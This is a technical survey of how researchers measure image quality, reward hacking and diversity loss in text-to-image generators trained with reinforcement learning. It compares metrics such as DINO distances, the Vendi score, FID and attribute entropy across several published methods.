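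None of these tests measures how the pictures look. He et al. trained a generator to count between one and nine objects and then asked it for ten. The base model was right 1% of the time, compared with 27% after training with a KL penalty of weight 0.01 and 28% after training without a penalty. Counting therefore improved equally well without the penalty, although GenEval training as a whole led to a large fall in HPSv3 in that setting. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.60 in that GenEval run, so a spelling test would also have missed the fall.

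### Failures on a few prompts

Average scores over DrawBench can hide the occasional reward hacking that Liu and colleagues acknowledge, but separate scores for each category can reveal it when the affected prompts are concentrated in a few categories.

For example, suppose the quality score falls by 0.5 in one of the 11 categories and stays the same in the others, and that the change in score on a single prompt varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall average falls by about 0.045. Over 200 prompts, its standard error is about 0.035, so the fall is only 1.3 times the standard error. The affected category has about 18 prompts and a standard error of 0.12, so the fall there is more than four times the standard error. With 11 categories, chance will sometimes produce a large-looking fall in one of them, but a fall of more than four standard errors would still stand out.

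UniGenBench, a benchmark from Wang, Li and colleagues, has 600 prompts covering 10 broad abilities, most of which are divided further, for a total of 27. Each prompt comes with one to five specific points that an image should satisfy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal model, checks them one by one. The group's training method raised the overall result by 5.84%, text by 12.69% and logical reasoning by 12.04%, so the other abilities must have gained less than 5.84% on average.

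These finer scores still depend on which points are listed. A checker that tests only whether a sign says OPEN and hangs above a door would not penalize letters that cover half the street. Failures can also be spread across categories, for instance if training distorts hands wherever they appear. If researchers published the score for every prompt, others could catch some of these failures by regrouping the scores and looking at the images whose scores fell most.

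### Different baselines for the same model

Comparing quality scores between papers is risky because the same base model can score differently in each. Liu et al. and He et al. both started from SD3.5-M, generated images of the same size with the same number of steps, and evaluated quality on DrawBench.

| Score for SD3.5-M before training | Flow-GRPO | GARDO |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 5.39 | 5.07 |
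| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.40 |

The differences in ImageReward and PickScore are small enough that different random seeds might explain them. Aesthetic differs by 0.32, more than twice the 0.14 drop that Liu and colleagues found after GenEval training with the penalty. The images were probably similar, since the other two scores nearly agree, so the Aesthetic gap more likely comes from the version of the predictor or from how each team prepared the images for it.

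Ignoring the baselines can reverse a comparison. After GenEval training, Flow-GRPO with the penalty has a higher Aesthetic score than GARDO's method (5.25 versus 5.09), but its score fell 0.14 from its own baseline, while GARDO's rose 0.02.

Baselines change with the prompts, even within one paper. Wang, Chen and colleagues measured UnifiedReward's coherence score for the base FLUX.1-dev at 3.762 on text prompts and 3.619 on GenEval prompts. That gap is about three times the 0.048 drop in coherence from the base model to the most heavily hacked generator on the text prompts.

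## Distances between images made from the same prompt

Researchers have to compare images with each other to measure variety, because a score for a single image can't show that a generator makes the same picture for every seed. They run one prompt with several seeds, compute a distance for every pair of images, reduce those distances to one number, and average that number over many prompts. The result depends on the distance measure and on how they summarize the distances for each prompt.

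### The distance between two images

The simplest distance compares two images pixel by pixel. *Variational Diffusion Auto-encoder* (2023) points out that a small shift, rotation or crop can make this distance large even though the images look alike, and that two images with different content can be closer together. Most researchers therefore pass each image through a trained vision network and compare the outputs.

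DINO is a family of networks that learn visual features from images without labels. The network turns image $x_i$ into a list of numbers $e_i$, its embedding, and the cosine distance between two images is

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{|e_i|\,|e_j|}$$

The distance is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The fraction subtracted from 1 is the cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.8 means a distance of 0.2.

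DreamSim also measures distance as one minus the cosine similarity, but its developers tuned the network on human judgements of which images look alike. That should bring its distances closer to human perception, although this needs checking on the images these generators make.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images location by location:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x, y) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot \big(f^l_{hw}(x) - f^l_{hw}(y)\big) \big\|^2$$

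Here $l$ runs over the layers of an image-recognition network, and $f^l_{hw}$ is the normalized feature at row $h$ and column $w$ of a layer with $H_l$ rows and $W_l$ columns. The weights $w_l$ multiply the features one by one and come from human judgements. Because LPIPS compares each location only with the same location in the other image, it gives a large distance between an image with a dog on the left and one with the same dog on the right. A DINO embedding describes the whole image and would probably change less when the dog moves. LPIPS may therefore be preferable for measuring differences in layout, and DINO for measuring differences between the dogs themselves.

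### From many distances to one number

With $N$ images for a prompt, the most common summary is the mean distance over all pairs:

$$\text{Div} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

The nearest-neighbour distance uses only the most similar other image for each one:

$$\text{NN} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \min_{j \neq i} d_{ij}$$

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took a third summary from ecology, where researchers describe a population by its effective number of species. They put the similarities between all images into an $N \times N$ matrix $K$, with ones on the diagonal, and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ of $K/N$, which always add up to 1. The Vendi score is

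$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

It equals $N$ when the images have nothing in common and 1 when they are all the same, so it works like a count of distinct images.

Friedman and Dieng also show that the mean distance becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If a large sample divides evenly among $m$ kinds of image that have nothing in common, the mean distance is about $1 - 1/m$. When a generator goes from eight kinds to four, its Vendi score halves, but its mean distance falls only from 0.875 to 0.75.

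Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, a paper on a training method for FLUX.1-dev, use the log geometric mean distance (LGMD), which is especially sensitive to near-duplicates:

$$\text{LGMD} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \log \frac{\|\varphi(x_i) - \varphi(x_j)\|_2}{\sqrt{D}}$$

The latent $\varphi(x)$ is the image compressed to a list of $D$ numbers. The fraction inside the logarithm is the typical difference between corresponding numbers in two latents. The logarithm gives very small distances a large effect. Li and colleagues generate ten images per prompt, which makes 45 pairs. If all 45 pairs are equally distant and one pair's distance then shrinks to a hundredth of its value, the mean distance falls by about 2%, while LGMD falls by 0.10. Latents keep the layout of the picture, so LGMD, like the pixel distance, probably overstates the difference between an image and a shifted copy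 of it.

### Four images, two kinds of sameness

Set A has four images, and every pair has a similarity of 2/3, like portraits of four people who look somewhat alike. Set B has two different portraits, each included twice, with a similarity of 0.5 between them.

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 1/3 | 0 |
| Vendi score | 2.31 | 1.75 |

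Set A has six pairs of images, each at a distance of 1/3. Set B has two pairs at 0 and four at 0.5, so its mean distance is also 1/3. For the Vendi score, the eigenvalues are 3/4 and three of 1/12 for set A, and 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0 for set B. These give scores equivalent to 2.31 distinct images for set A and 1.75 for set B. If the duplicates in set B have identical latents, its LGMD is minus infinity.

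If a paper reports only the mean distance, readers can't tell whether a generator makes moderately similar images or exact copies of two images. The nearest-neighbour distance detects the copies in set B but doesn't measure how different the two portraits are. It would still be 0 if they had nothing in common.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family with an adjustable order $q$:

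$$\text{VS}_q = \Big(\sum_{i} \lambda_i^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The ordinary score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1. As $q$ goes to infinity, the score becomes one divided by the largest eigenvalue. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and the infinite order for detecting duplicates, because it found that order the most sensitive to them. The four-image example is an exception because the largest eigenvalue is 3/4 in both sets. The infinite order therefore gives 1.33 for each, while an order of 0.1 gives 3.78 for set A and 1.97 for set B. In sets as symmetrical as these, the largest eigenvalue depends only on the mean similarity, so the infinite order gives no information beyond the mean distance.

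### Distance from the base model's images

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images. It uses the features that Inception, an image-recognition network, computes for each image, and it summarizes each collection by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features. *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (2026), which applies the same formula to latents, gives it as

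$$\text{FD} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Studies of reinforcement learning can use FID to compare images from the base model with images from the trained model. FID then measures any drift from the base model, including a change in variety. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the base model's images have a standard deviation of 2 on that feature. FID is 1 if training shifts every image by 1. It is also 1 if the mean stays the same and the standard deviation either falls to 1 or rises to 3. The same value can therefore mean a change of style, less variety or more variety.

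FID can also miss a complete collapse within prompts, because researchers usually pool the images from all prompts. If an image feature has a variance of 4 between prompts and 1 within each prompt, the pooled variance is 5. After training, a generator might produce the same image for every seed of a prompt, with that image equivalent to one random draw from the base model's distribution for the prompt. Over many prompts, the pooled mean and variance would stay about the same, so FID would be close to 0 despite the lack of variety within each prompt.

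### GARDO's results

He and colleagues report the mean distance between DINOv3 embeddings for their DrawBench images. The values in their table appear to be multiplied by 100, since a cosine distance can't exceed 2. All the versions below start from SD3.5-M.

| Training | Task accuracy | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | – | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
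| Text, KL penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO without its diversity term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval, KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty, variety fell by 17% after text training and by 29% after GenEval training. These runs cover two of Flow-GRPO's three tasks but not the third, PickScore training, where Liu and colleagues saw the collapse.

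A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 on all images kept nearly all of the base model's variety. But training was slower, and GenEval accuracy was only 0.81 after the same number of steps. These two runs also didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, but skipping that step had little effect on variety in the runs without a penalty.

After GenEval training, variety was 19.98 without GARDO's diversity term and 24.95 with it, 14% above the base model. After text training, the term brought variety back almost to the base model's level.

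The table has no margins of error, but they can be roughly estimated from another study. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (Bhat, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured FLUX.1-dev's mean distance in DINOv2, an earlier version of DINO, and found a standard deviation across prompts of about 18% of the mean. If the spread is similar here, the standard error over 200 prompts is a little over 1%, or about 0.3 on GARDO's scale. The falls to 18.15 and 15.6 and the rise to 24.95 are much larger than that, but the gap between 21.60 and 21.84 is not. This estimate covers only variation from the choice of prompts, and a second training run might differ by more.

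### DiverseGRPO's results

*DiverseGRPO* reports the mean DreamSim distance between images, along with FID against the base model's images. Its baseline is Flow-GRPO without the KL penalty.

| Base model and training reward | DreamSim, baseline | DreamSim, DiverseGRPO | FID, baseline | FID, DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 0.1278 | 0.1517 | 56.2 | 43.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.1382 | 0.1575 | 68.7 | 62.5 |
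| SD3.5-M, HPSv3 | 0.1625 | 0.1851 | 34.0 | 29.8 |

Variety was 14% to 19% higher than in the baseline, and image quality scores were about the same or slightly higher. For SD3.5-M with PickScore, ImageReward rose from 1.365 to 1.401 and PickScore from 0.8809 to 0.8837.

The table has no row for the base models, so it doesn't show how much variety training removed or how much of that loss the method prevented. If SD3.5-M had a DreamSim distance of 0.16 before training, the baseline would have lost 20% of its variety and DiverseGRPO 5%, so the method would have prevented about three quarters of the loss. If the distance was 0.30, the losses would be 57% and 49%, and the method would have prevented only about a seventh. FID doesn't show this either, because its fall from 56.2 to 43.1 may reflect less drift in style as well as more variety.

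The choice of baseline also makes the method look better. This baseline has no KL penalty, and in GARDO's experiments the penalty was enough to keep almost all the variety on two other tasks. A comparison with a baseline that includes the penalty, trained for longer until its quality matched, would show how much the new method adds to this standard remedy.

### Grading in the training feature space

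Both methods use the same feature space for training and evaluation, so a gain in measured variety is partly a gain in the training objective.

GARDO measures the distance in DINOv3 features from each image to its nearest neighbour among the images made from the same prompt, and multiplies positive advantages by that distance. If two images each have an advantage of +1.4 and their nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.30 and 0.05, their advantages become +0.42 and +0.07. Negative advantages stay the same, so an image with a below-average reward gains nothing from being unusual.

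The evaluation uses the mean distance instead. An image's mean distance to the others is never smaller than its distance to the nearest one, so training that raises nearest-neighbour distances also raises the minimum possible mean distance.

DiverseGRPO computes DreamSim distances between the images in a group and sorts the images into clusters. It then adds a weight times $\sqrt{N/n_k}$ to each image's reward, where $N$ is the size of the group and $n_k$ is the size of the image's cluster. In a group of 12 that divides into clusters of nine and three, the bonus before weighting is 1.15 for images in the large cluster and 2 for those in the small one. The evaluation also uses DreamSim.

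This overlap could do harm because the feature space doesn't represent variety perfectly. A generator could learn changes that move embeddings apart but that people hardly notice, just as it can learn gloss that raises HPSv2.1 scores. Measuring distance in features that training didn't use would help to detect this.

In *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their training method with several others, including GARDO, on FLUX.1-dev, using the same prompts and seeds for all of them. They report LGMD and the mean cosine distance in DINOv2 feature space.

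| Generator | LGMD, GenEval | DINOv2, GenEval | LGMD, text | DINOv2, text | LGMD, PickScore | DINOv2, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (base model) | −0.031 | 0.211 | −0.040 | 0.215 | −0.056 | 0.214 |
| Flow-GRPO | −0.089 | 0.198 | −0.089 | 0.211 | −0.104 | 0.212 |
| GARDO | 0.009 | 0.235 | 0.061 | 0.231 | −0.057 | 0.209 |
| Uni-TMPO (their method) | 0.136 | 0.248 | 0.115 | 0.235 | 0.199 | 0.258 |

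After GenEval and text training, GARDO scored higher than the base model on both DINOv2 and LGMD. The DINOv2 result isn't strong evidence because GARDO trains on a closely related network, DINOv3. But LGMD uses unrelated features, and the team had no reason to favor a rival method, so the gain isn't only a product of DINOv3. After PickScore training, GARDO was level with the base model on LGMD and slightly below it on DINOv2.

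Flow-GRPO loses much less diversity in this table than in GARDO's own experiments. After GenEval training, its DINOv2 distance was 6% below the base model's, whereas in GARDO's experiments the DINOv3 distance of SD3.5-M trained without a penalty fell 29%. The base models differ, and the length of training and the use of the penalty may differ too.

DiverseGRPO has a weaker check. FID, structural similarity (SSIM) and BeyondFID, which compare its images with the base model's without using DreamSim, improved in all three set-ups. But DiverseGRPO also penalizes departures from the base model during the first four sampling steps, and its baseline does not, so its images would probably stay closer to the base model's even if different seeds still gave similar pictures. Distances between seeds in DINO features would be a better test.

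### Noise and defects

Any difference between two images increases the distance between them, including damage to one of them. The clearest case comes from Bhat and colleagues, who tested ways to make FLUX.1-dev's samples more varied without training. One of these methods, Shielded Diffusion, pushes images away from one another during sampling. Another, from *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (Kim, Um and Ye, 2025), adjusts the starting noises before sampling so that they produce different images. A third, Group Inference, generates many candidates and keeps a varied subset.

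| Sampling method | DINOv2 distance | Vendi score | DreamSim | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.57 | 2.77 | 0.27 | 32.43 |
| Shielded Diffusion | 0.61 | 3.35 | 0.40 | 32.11 |
| Contrastive noise optimization | 0.63 | 3.46 | 0.39 | 31.97 |
| Group Inference, best 8 of 128 | 0.70 | 3.61 | 0.37 | 32.37 |
| Bhat and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 3.57 | 0.40 | 32.05 |

Shielded Diffusion ties for the highest DreamSim distance, 48% above ordinary sampling, but its DINOv2 distance is only 7% above. It ranks above Group Inference on DreamSim and below it on DINOv2, so the choice of features can change the ranking. Bhat and colleagues, whose own method competes with Shielded Diffusion, report that it causes visual artifacts. Its CLIP score fell by just 1%, so that score barely reflects the reported artifacts.

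Small defects in the images could produce a difference as large as GARDO's. If each image's embedding has length 1 and a defect adds a component of length $r$ in a direction unrelated to the other embeddings, a similarity of $s$ between two images becomes $s/(1+r^2)$. The base model's variety of 21.84 corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.78, and GARDO's 24.95 to about 0.75. An $r$ of about 0.2 would account for the whole increase. A new background in each image could have the same effect on the embeddings, so the variety score alone doesn't show whether the images gained defects or new backgrounds.

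Image defects can raise or lower the measured distance, depending on whether they vary between images. If every image has the same grain or the same blurred background, the embeddings all shift in the same direction and the distances between them may shrink. This may have happened after GenEval training without a penalty, where He and colleagues describe noisy images with blurred backgrounds and report the lowest variety in their table. Defects that differ from seed to seed, such as a distorted hand in one image and a stray object in another, would increase the distance.

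Noise that differs between images raises LGMD. If a generator returned the same picture for every seed and added fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 to each number in its latent, two copies would typically differ by $0.7\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.99, per number. LGMD would be about −0.01, slightly above the −0.03 that Ma, Li and colleagues measured for the untrained FLUX.1-dev on GenEval. The pictures would be badly corrupted, because the noise would be as large as the usual difference between two of the base model's images. Bhat and colleagues saw such corruption when they added noise to FLUX's latents during sampling.

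### Seeds, guidance and the sampler

Some of these measures change with the number of seeds, even for the same generator. The mean distance and LGMD average over pairs, so extra seeds make them more precise without raising or lowering them on average. The nearest-neighbour distance tends to fall, because each image has more chances of a close match. The Vendi score rises with more seeds. If every pair of images has a similarity of 2/3, as in set A, the score is 2.31 with four images, 3.23 with eight and 5.09 with 24.

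More seeds also make rare repetition easier to find. If a generator returns the same stock portrait for 20% of seeds and different portraits otherwise, the stock portrait will appear at least twice in 18% of four-seed samples and 62% of ten-seed samples. GARDO's evaluation used four images per prompt. DiverseGRPO's experimental section gives the guidance strength and the number of sampling steps but not the number of seeds per prompt.

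Guidance strength also affects these distances. Kim and colleagues write that strong guidance often collapses a model's outputs into a few dominant kinds of image, and that independent starting noises can still lead to similar pictures. Comparing models at different guidance strengths can therefore reverse a result. For example, the base model might have a mean distance of 0.22 with guidance and 0.30 without it, while the trained model has 0.25 without it. The trained model's distance is then 14% higher than that of the guided base model, but 17% lower than that of the unguided base model.

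The sampler also affects these distances, because images that share their early denoising steps resemble each other. *DiverseGRPO* tested this by letting samples share a growing number of steps before they separated. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. GARDO gives all images in a training group the same starting noise, so distances within a group reflect only the noise added during sampling. Distances between images from separate seeds also reflect the starting noise. The two distances can differ a lot, and only the second measures how much images vary when a user generates again from the same prompt.

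These choices make it risky to compare numbers between papers. For FLUX.1-dev on GenEval prompts, Bhat and colleagues measured a mean DINOv2 cosine distance of 0.57, while Ma, Li and colleagues measured 0.211 on their GenEval task. This gap is far larger than any effect of training in either paper. It could come from different prompts, different ways of extracting the DINOv2 features, or shared starting noise.

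DiverseGRPO's results have no row for the base model, and a DreamSim distance from another paper can't fill the gap, because the base model has to run on the same prompts and seeds as the trained one. Bhat and colleagues report a distance of 0.27 for FLUX.1-dev, about twice the 0.1382 of the PickScore-trained baseline in DiverseGRPO. Both papers use a guidance strength of 3.5 and 28 steps, but Bhat and colleagues used GenEval's short prompts about objects, which leave most of the picture open. More detailed prompts would leave less room to vary, so the difference between the two distances doesn't show that training removed half the variety.

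### Variety above the base model

GARDO's 24.95 after GenEval training is higher than the base model's 21.84, and a rise can be as hard to interpret as a fall.

The increase in variety could be called a gain because the base model isn't an ideal standard. Bhat and colleagues describe FLUX.1-dev producing nearly redundant pictures for "a portrait photo of a woman" before any reinforcement learning. Training could lead a generator to make more of the acceptable pictures that the base model rarely produces. In a toy problem, He and colleagues show their method finding a cluster of high-reward points that is a tenth as likely as the others under the base model. The CLIP score of their GenEval-trained generator also rose, from 28.2 to 29.4, so the images probably didn't become more varied by ignoring the prompt.

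However, the HPSv3 score is lower than the base model's, at 9.27 against 9.70. GARDO lets only images with positive advantages benefit from being unusual, but this gives partial protection against defects at best. An image can earn a high GenEval reward for having the right objects in the right colours and still have a strange background or a distorted hand. GARDO's penalty on suspicious images should discourage some of these defects, but the diversity term counteracts it when a defect makes an image unusual.

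Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score alongside a quality metric, but averaging the two separately can still mislead. Suppose the base model's four images for a prompt are all 0.3 apart. After training, three images are 0.2 apart, and the fourth is unusable and 0.6 from each of the others. The mean distance rises from 0.3 to 0.4, although the three usable images have become more alike. If average quality drops only slightly, readers could conclude that the model traded a little quality for more variety.

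Researchers could avoid this by removing images that fail a check for quality and prompt agreement before computing the distances. They should apply the same check to both models and report how many images each one lost. In the example, the distance would drop from 0.3 to 0.2, and a quarter of the trained model's images would fail the check. Researchers could also run the base model at several guidance strengths to see whether the trained model combines variety and prompt agreement better than the base model does with lower guidance.

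A single distance also combines differences in faces, style, layout and lighting, and *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that one metric is not enough. The distance could rise even as one kind of variety falls, for example if backgrounds became more varied while faces became more alike.

Whether GARDO raised variety above the base model's also depended on the training algorithm. When He and colleagues combined GARDO with DiffusionNFT instead of GRPO, again on GenEval, variety fell from 21.84 to 14.57, while HPSv3 rose from 9.70 to 12.17. The variety score was still the highest of any DiffusionNFT version they trained. After the same number of steps, DiffusionNFT reached 13.87 with a KL penalty on all images and 11.78 without a penalty.

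## Sameness across prompts, styles and attributes

Distances between images generated from different seeds measure variety within one prompt. A generator can keep that variety and still become more uniform in other ways, but most reinforcement learning studies don't measure this.

### Variety beyond one prompt

Variety across prompts is how much images differ from one prompt to another. It falls when a generator develops a house style, a look that appears whatever the prompt. Variety along an attribute is how evenly images spread over the possible values of one property, such as lighting, viewpoint or the apparent age of a face. Coverage is the share of categories in a list, such as dishes from different countries, that the generator can depict.

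In the earlier example, an image feature has a variance of 4 between prompts and 1 within each. Training might make the images for different prompts look more alike, so that the variance between prompts falls to 1 while the variance within each stays at 1. Distances between seeds for the same prompt would not change. FID against the base model's images would rise, because the pooled variance falls from 5 to 2, but a change of style alone could give the same FID.

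The variety scores from GARDO, DiverseGRPO and Uni-TMPO all compare images generated from the same prompt. Of the reinforcement learning studies discussed so far, only *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* measures several kinds of variety separately. Its benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four dimensions: identity, style, layout and tone. Each prompt specifies an attribute the image should have, and each dimension has its own score. The paper reports that existing training methods produce similar faces, styles, layouts and tones even when the prompts specify different ones. In one example, a prompt for a minimalist picture produces an oily, overworked image that the reward model scores highly. The same team designed the benchmark and a method that does well on it, so an independent evaluation would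 be useful.

DivGenBench prompts specify what should vary, so they test whether a generator still follows instructions. A generator could do well on them by drawing different faces on request, even if it draws the same face whenever the prompt doesn't describe one. Detecting that sameness requires prompts that leave the attribute unspecified.

### Attribute entropy

Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, used such prompts. A language model writes prompts that mention a concept, such as a cookie, without describing it. It also writes questions about the concept's attributes ("What is the shape of the cookie?") and lists the possible answers. GPT-4o then answers the questions for each image. If a share $p_v$ of the images has the value $v$, and there are $n$ possible values, the score is the normalized entropy:

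$$\hat H = \frac{-\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v}{\log_2 n}$$

It is 0 when every image has the same value and 1 when the values are equally common.

Suppose an image can have daylight, sunset, studio or neon lighting. If each accounts for 25% of images, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four values, and the score is 1.00. If training moves the shares to 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the entropy is 0.85 bits and the score is 0.42.

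The mean distance between images could hide this change. Suppose two images with different lighting are 0.04 further apart than two with the same lighting, and the mean distance starts at 0.22. The chance that two images differ in lighting falls from 75% to 27%, which lowers the mean distance by only about 0.02. If poses also become slightly more varied and add 0.02 to the mean distance, it returns to 0.22.

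Entropy also depends on whether the images come from one prompt or several. If four prompts each always produce a different type of lighting, the score is 0 for each prompt and 1 for all four together. A house style would lower the pooled score too. Rassin and colleagues report both scores. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.32 within prompts and 0.47 across the six prompts for each concept, and Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.34 and 0.47. The older Stable Diffusion 1.4 was more varied, at 0.53 and 0.64.

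Reinforcement learning on FLUX.1-dev starts from a generator that is already quite uniform. For the prompt "a princess at a children's party", the model scored 0.22 and consistently drew a white princess in a dress and tiara. The team attributes part of this uniformity to training captions that leave out what the pictures show.

They tested 12 generators as released, using 60,000 images from each, and did not compare versions before and after reinforcement learning. At their price of about $0.75 per attribute, such a comparison across all 405 attributes would cost roughly $300 per generator, plus the cost of making the images.

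Errors by the model that labels the images can make a uniform generator look varied. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 90.2% of 1,000 images. If a generator always used daylight but the labeling model mislabeled 9% of its images, spread evenly over the other three types, the entropy score would be 0.29 instead of 0. In a separate test on the shape of cakes, agreement ranged from 88% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 99.5% for SDXL-Turbo, so part of a difference in entropy between generators could come from labeling errors.

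The entropy score doesn't depend on which value is most common, so a generator that goes from 85% daylight to 85% neon keeps its score of 0.42. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares, would be 0.8 here on a scale from 0 to 1. Rassin and colleagues used this distance to compare three older Stable Diffusion models with their training data. It had almost no correlation with FID (0.12, 0 and 0), so a steady FID is poor evidence that attributes have kept their shares. Using the same distance to compare a base model with its trained version would show a change of default that entropy misses.

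### How people judge variety

Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, studied how to ask people about variety. They first made image sets with known answers. For example, eight roses in eight colours should count as more varied in colour than eight kinds of red flower. Raters saw two sets side by side and could answer that the left or the right was more diverse, that the two were equal, or that they couldn't tell.

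When the question didn't name an attribute, raters gave the expected answer 30.0% of the time for sets of four and 26.7% for sets of eight, close to the 25% that guessing among four answers would give. Naming the attribute raised these rates to 82.5% and 53.3%. The rate for sets of eight reached 77.9% when raters also had to count the different values in each set before comparing them.

The low scores when the question named no attribute show that a general question about variety can't reveal whether one attribute has become uniform. People may still see variety correctly, since eight kinds of red flower are varied in an ordinary sense, but a rater who said so would be marked wrong. Raters would also probably notice if a generator began to return nearly the same picture for every seed.

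The team used the version with counting to compare five generators, including Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1, on 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute. They made 20 images per prompt and mixed them into sets of eight, and five raters judged each comparison. Twenty people gave 24,591 ratings, including the pilot. Ten comparisons for each prompt and pair of generators would come to 43,000 ratings, so the team probably collected only part of the full design. The raters agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

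Albuquerque and colleagues used these ratings to check the Vendi score, a count of effectively distinct images. Among pairs that raters did not consider equal, the set with the higher score was the one they found more varied about 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Computing the score with features from different networks, such as DINOv2 and Inception, made little difference. Accuracy rose to about 80% on the 24% of comparisons where raters' counts differed by more than four.

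A generator before and after reinforcement learning may differ less than two generators from different companies, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. That accuracy can still be enough for an average over many prompts. If a trained generator is less varied on each of 200 prompts, and the score is right 65% of the time with independent errors, it will be right on about 130 prompts, more than four standard errors above the 100 expected by chance. Errors that all favored the same generator would not average out.

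A claim that variety "stayed stable" needs a measure that can recognize equal variety. The team also tested for this, and none of the feature sets was much better than guessing at separating the pairs that raters called equal from the rest. A person may therefore see a noticeable difference in variety between two generators with nearly the same Vendi score.

The team also tried features from models that read a question along with the image, hoping the question would direct the features to the right attribute. Asking about the attribute worked no better than asking "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", which suggests that the features barely depended on the text.

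### Similarity along a named attribute

Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, built a measure that does depend on the text. They showed people three images and an aspect, such as lighting or the subject's pose, and asked which image differed most from the other two in that aspect. They collected about a million votes on some 24,000 triplets and used them to fine-tune a vision-language model. The resulting measure, TPIPS (text-prompted image perceptual similarity), compares two images on a named aspect.

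If $s_{12}$ is the similarity of images 1 and 2 in the named aspect, the predicted chance that people will pick image 3 as the odd one out is

$$p(3) = \frac{e^{s_{12}/\tau}}{e^{s_{12}/\tau} + e^{s_{13}/\tau} + e^{s_{23}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the prediction. With $s_{12} = 0.9$, the other two similarities at 0.8 and $\tau = 0.1$, the chance is 58%. Training adjusts the model until these predictions match the votes.

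On new triplets, a randomly chosen rater agreed with LPIPS 46.2% of the time and with DreamSim 50.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Neither metric's result depends on which aspect the question names. Two raters agreed 67.5% of the time, and TPIPS's agreement with a rater was within 2.8 points of that. DreamSim, the distance used in DiverseGRPO's evaluation, is therefore a poor guide to any single attribute.

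TPIPS can't fully separate an attribute from the object that has it. In one test of object count, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues found that TPIPS scored a pair of ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other things. If a generator began drawing one kind of dog for every seed, TPIPS scores for lighting might also show less variety, even if the lighting varied as much as before.

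Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *T-DIG*, turned TPIPS into a score for a set of images. For a named attribute, TPIPS gives each image an embedding, and the team computes the Vendi score of the embeddings. With $K$ images, they rescale it as

$$D = \frac{\text{VS} - 1}{K - 1}$$

so that it is 0 when all the images look the same in that attribute and 1 when they have nothing in common. A value of 0.211 for four images corresponds to 1.63 distinct images.

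The team uses reinforcement learning only to train a language model that rewrites the prompt so that the images vary as the user asked. The image generator stays frozen, so the study doesn't show how reinforcement learning affects a generator's own variety. It does show that general and attribute-specific measures of diversity can give conflicting results. The table gives results for SD3.5-M, with rescaled Vendi scores in the first three columns. The competing method CADS adds noise to the prompt's embedding during sampling.

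| Method | Requested attribute (TPIPS) | General (DINOv2) | General (DreamSim) | Match with prompt (VQAScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.211 | 0.338 | 0.364 | 0.801 |
| CADS | 0.298 | 0.524 | 0.560 | 0.759 |
| T-DIG, half strength | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.470 | 0.787 |

CADS ranks first on the general scores, but T-DIG ranks first on TPIPS, and human raters agreed with TPIPS. The raters saw the requested attribute and scored each set of images from 1 to 10 on how much it varied along that attribute. Across four generators, average scores were 7.4 to 8.3 for T-DIG and 3.9 to 5.1 for CADS. This supports TPIPS as a measure of what people see, though T-DIG had also trained on TPIPS.

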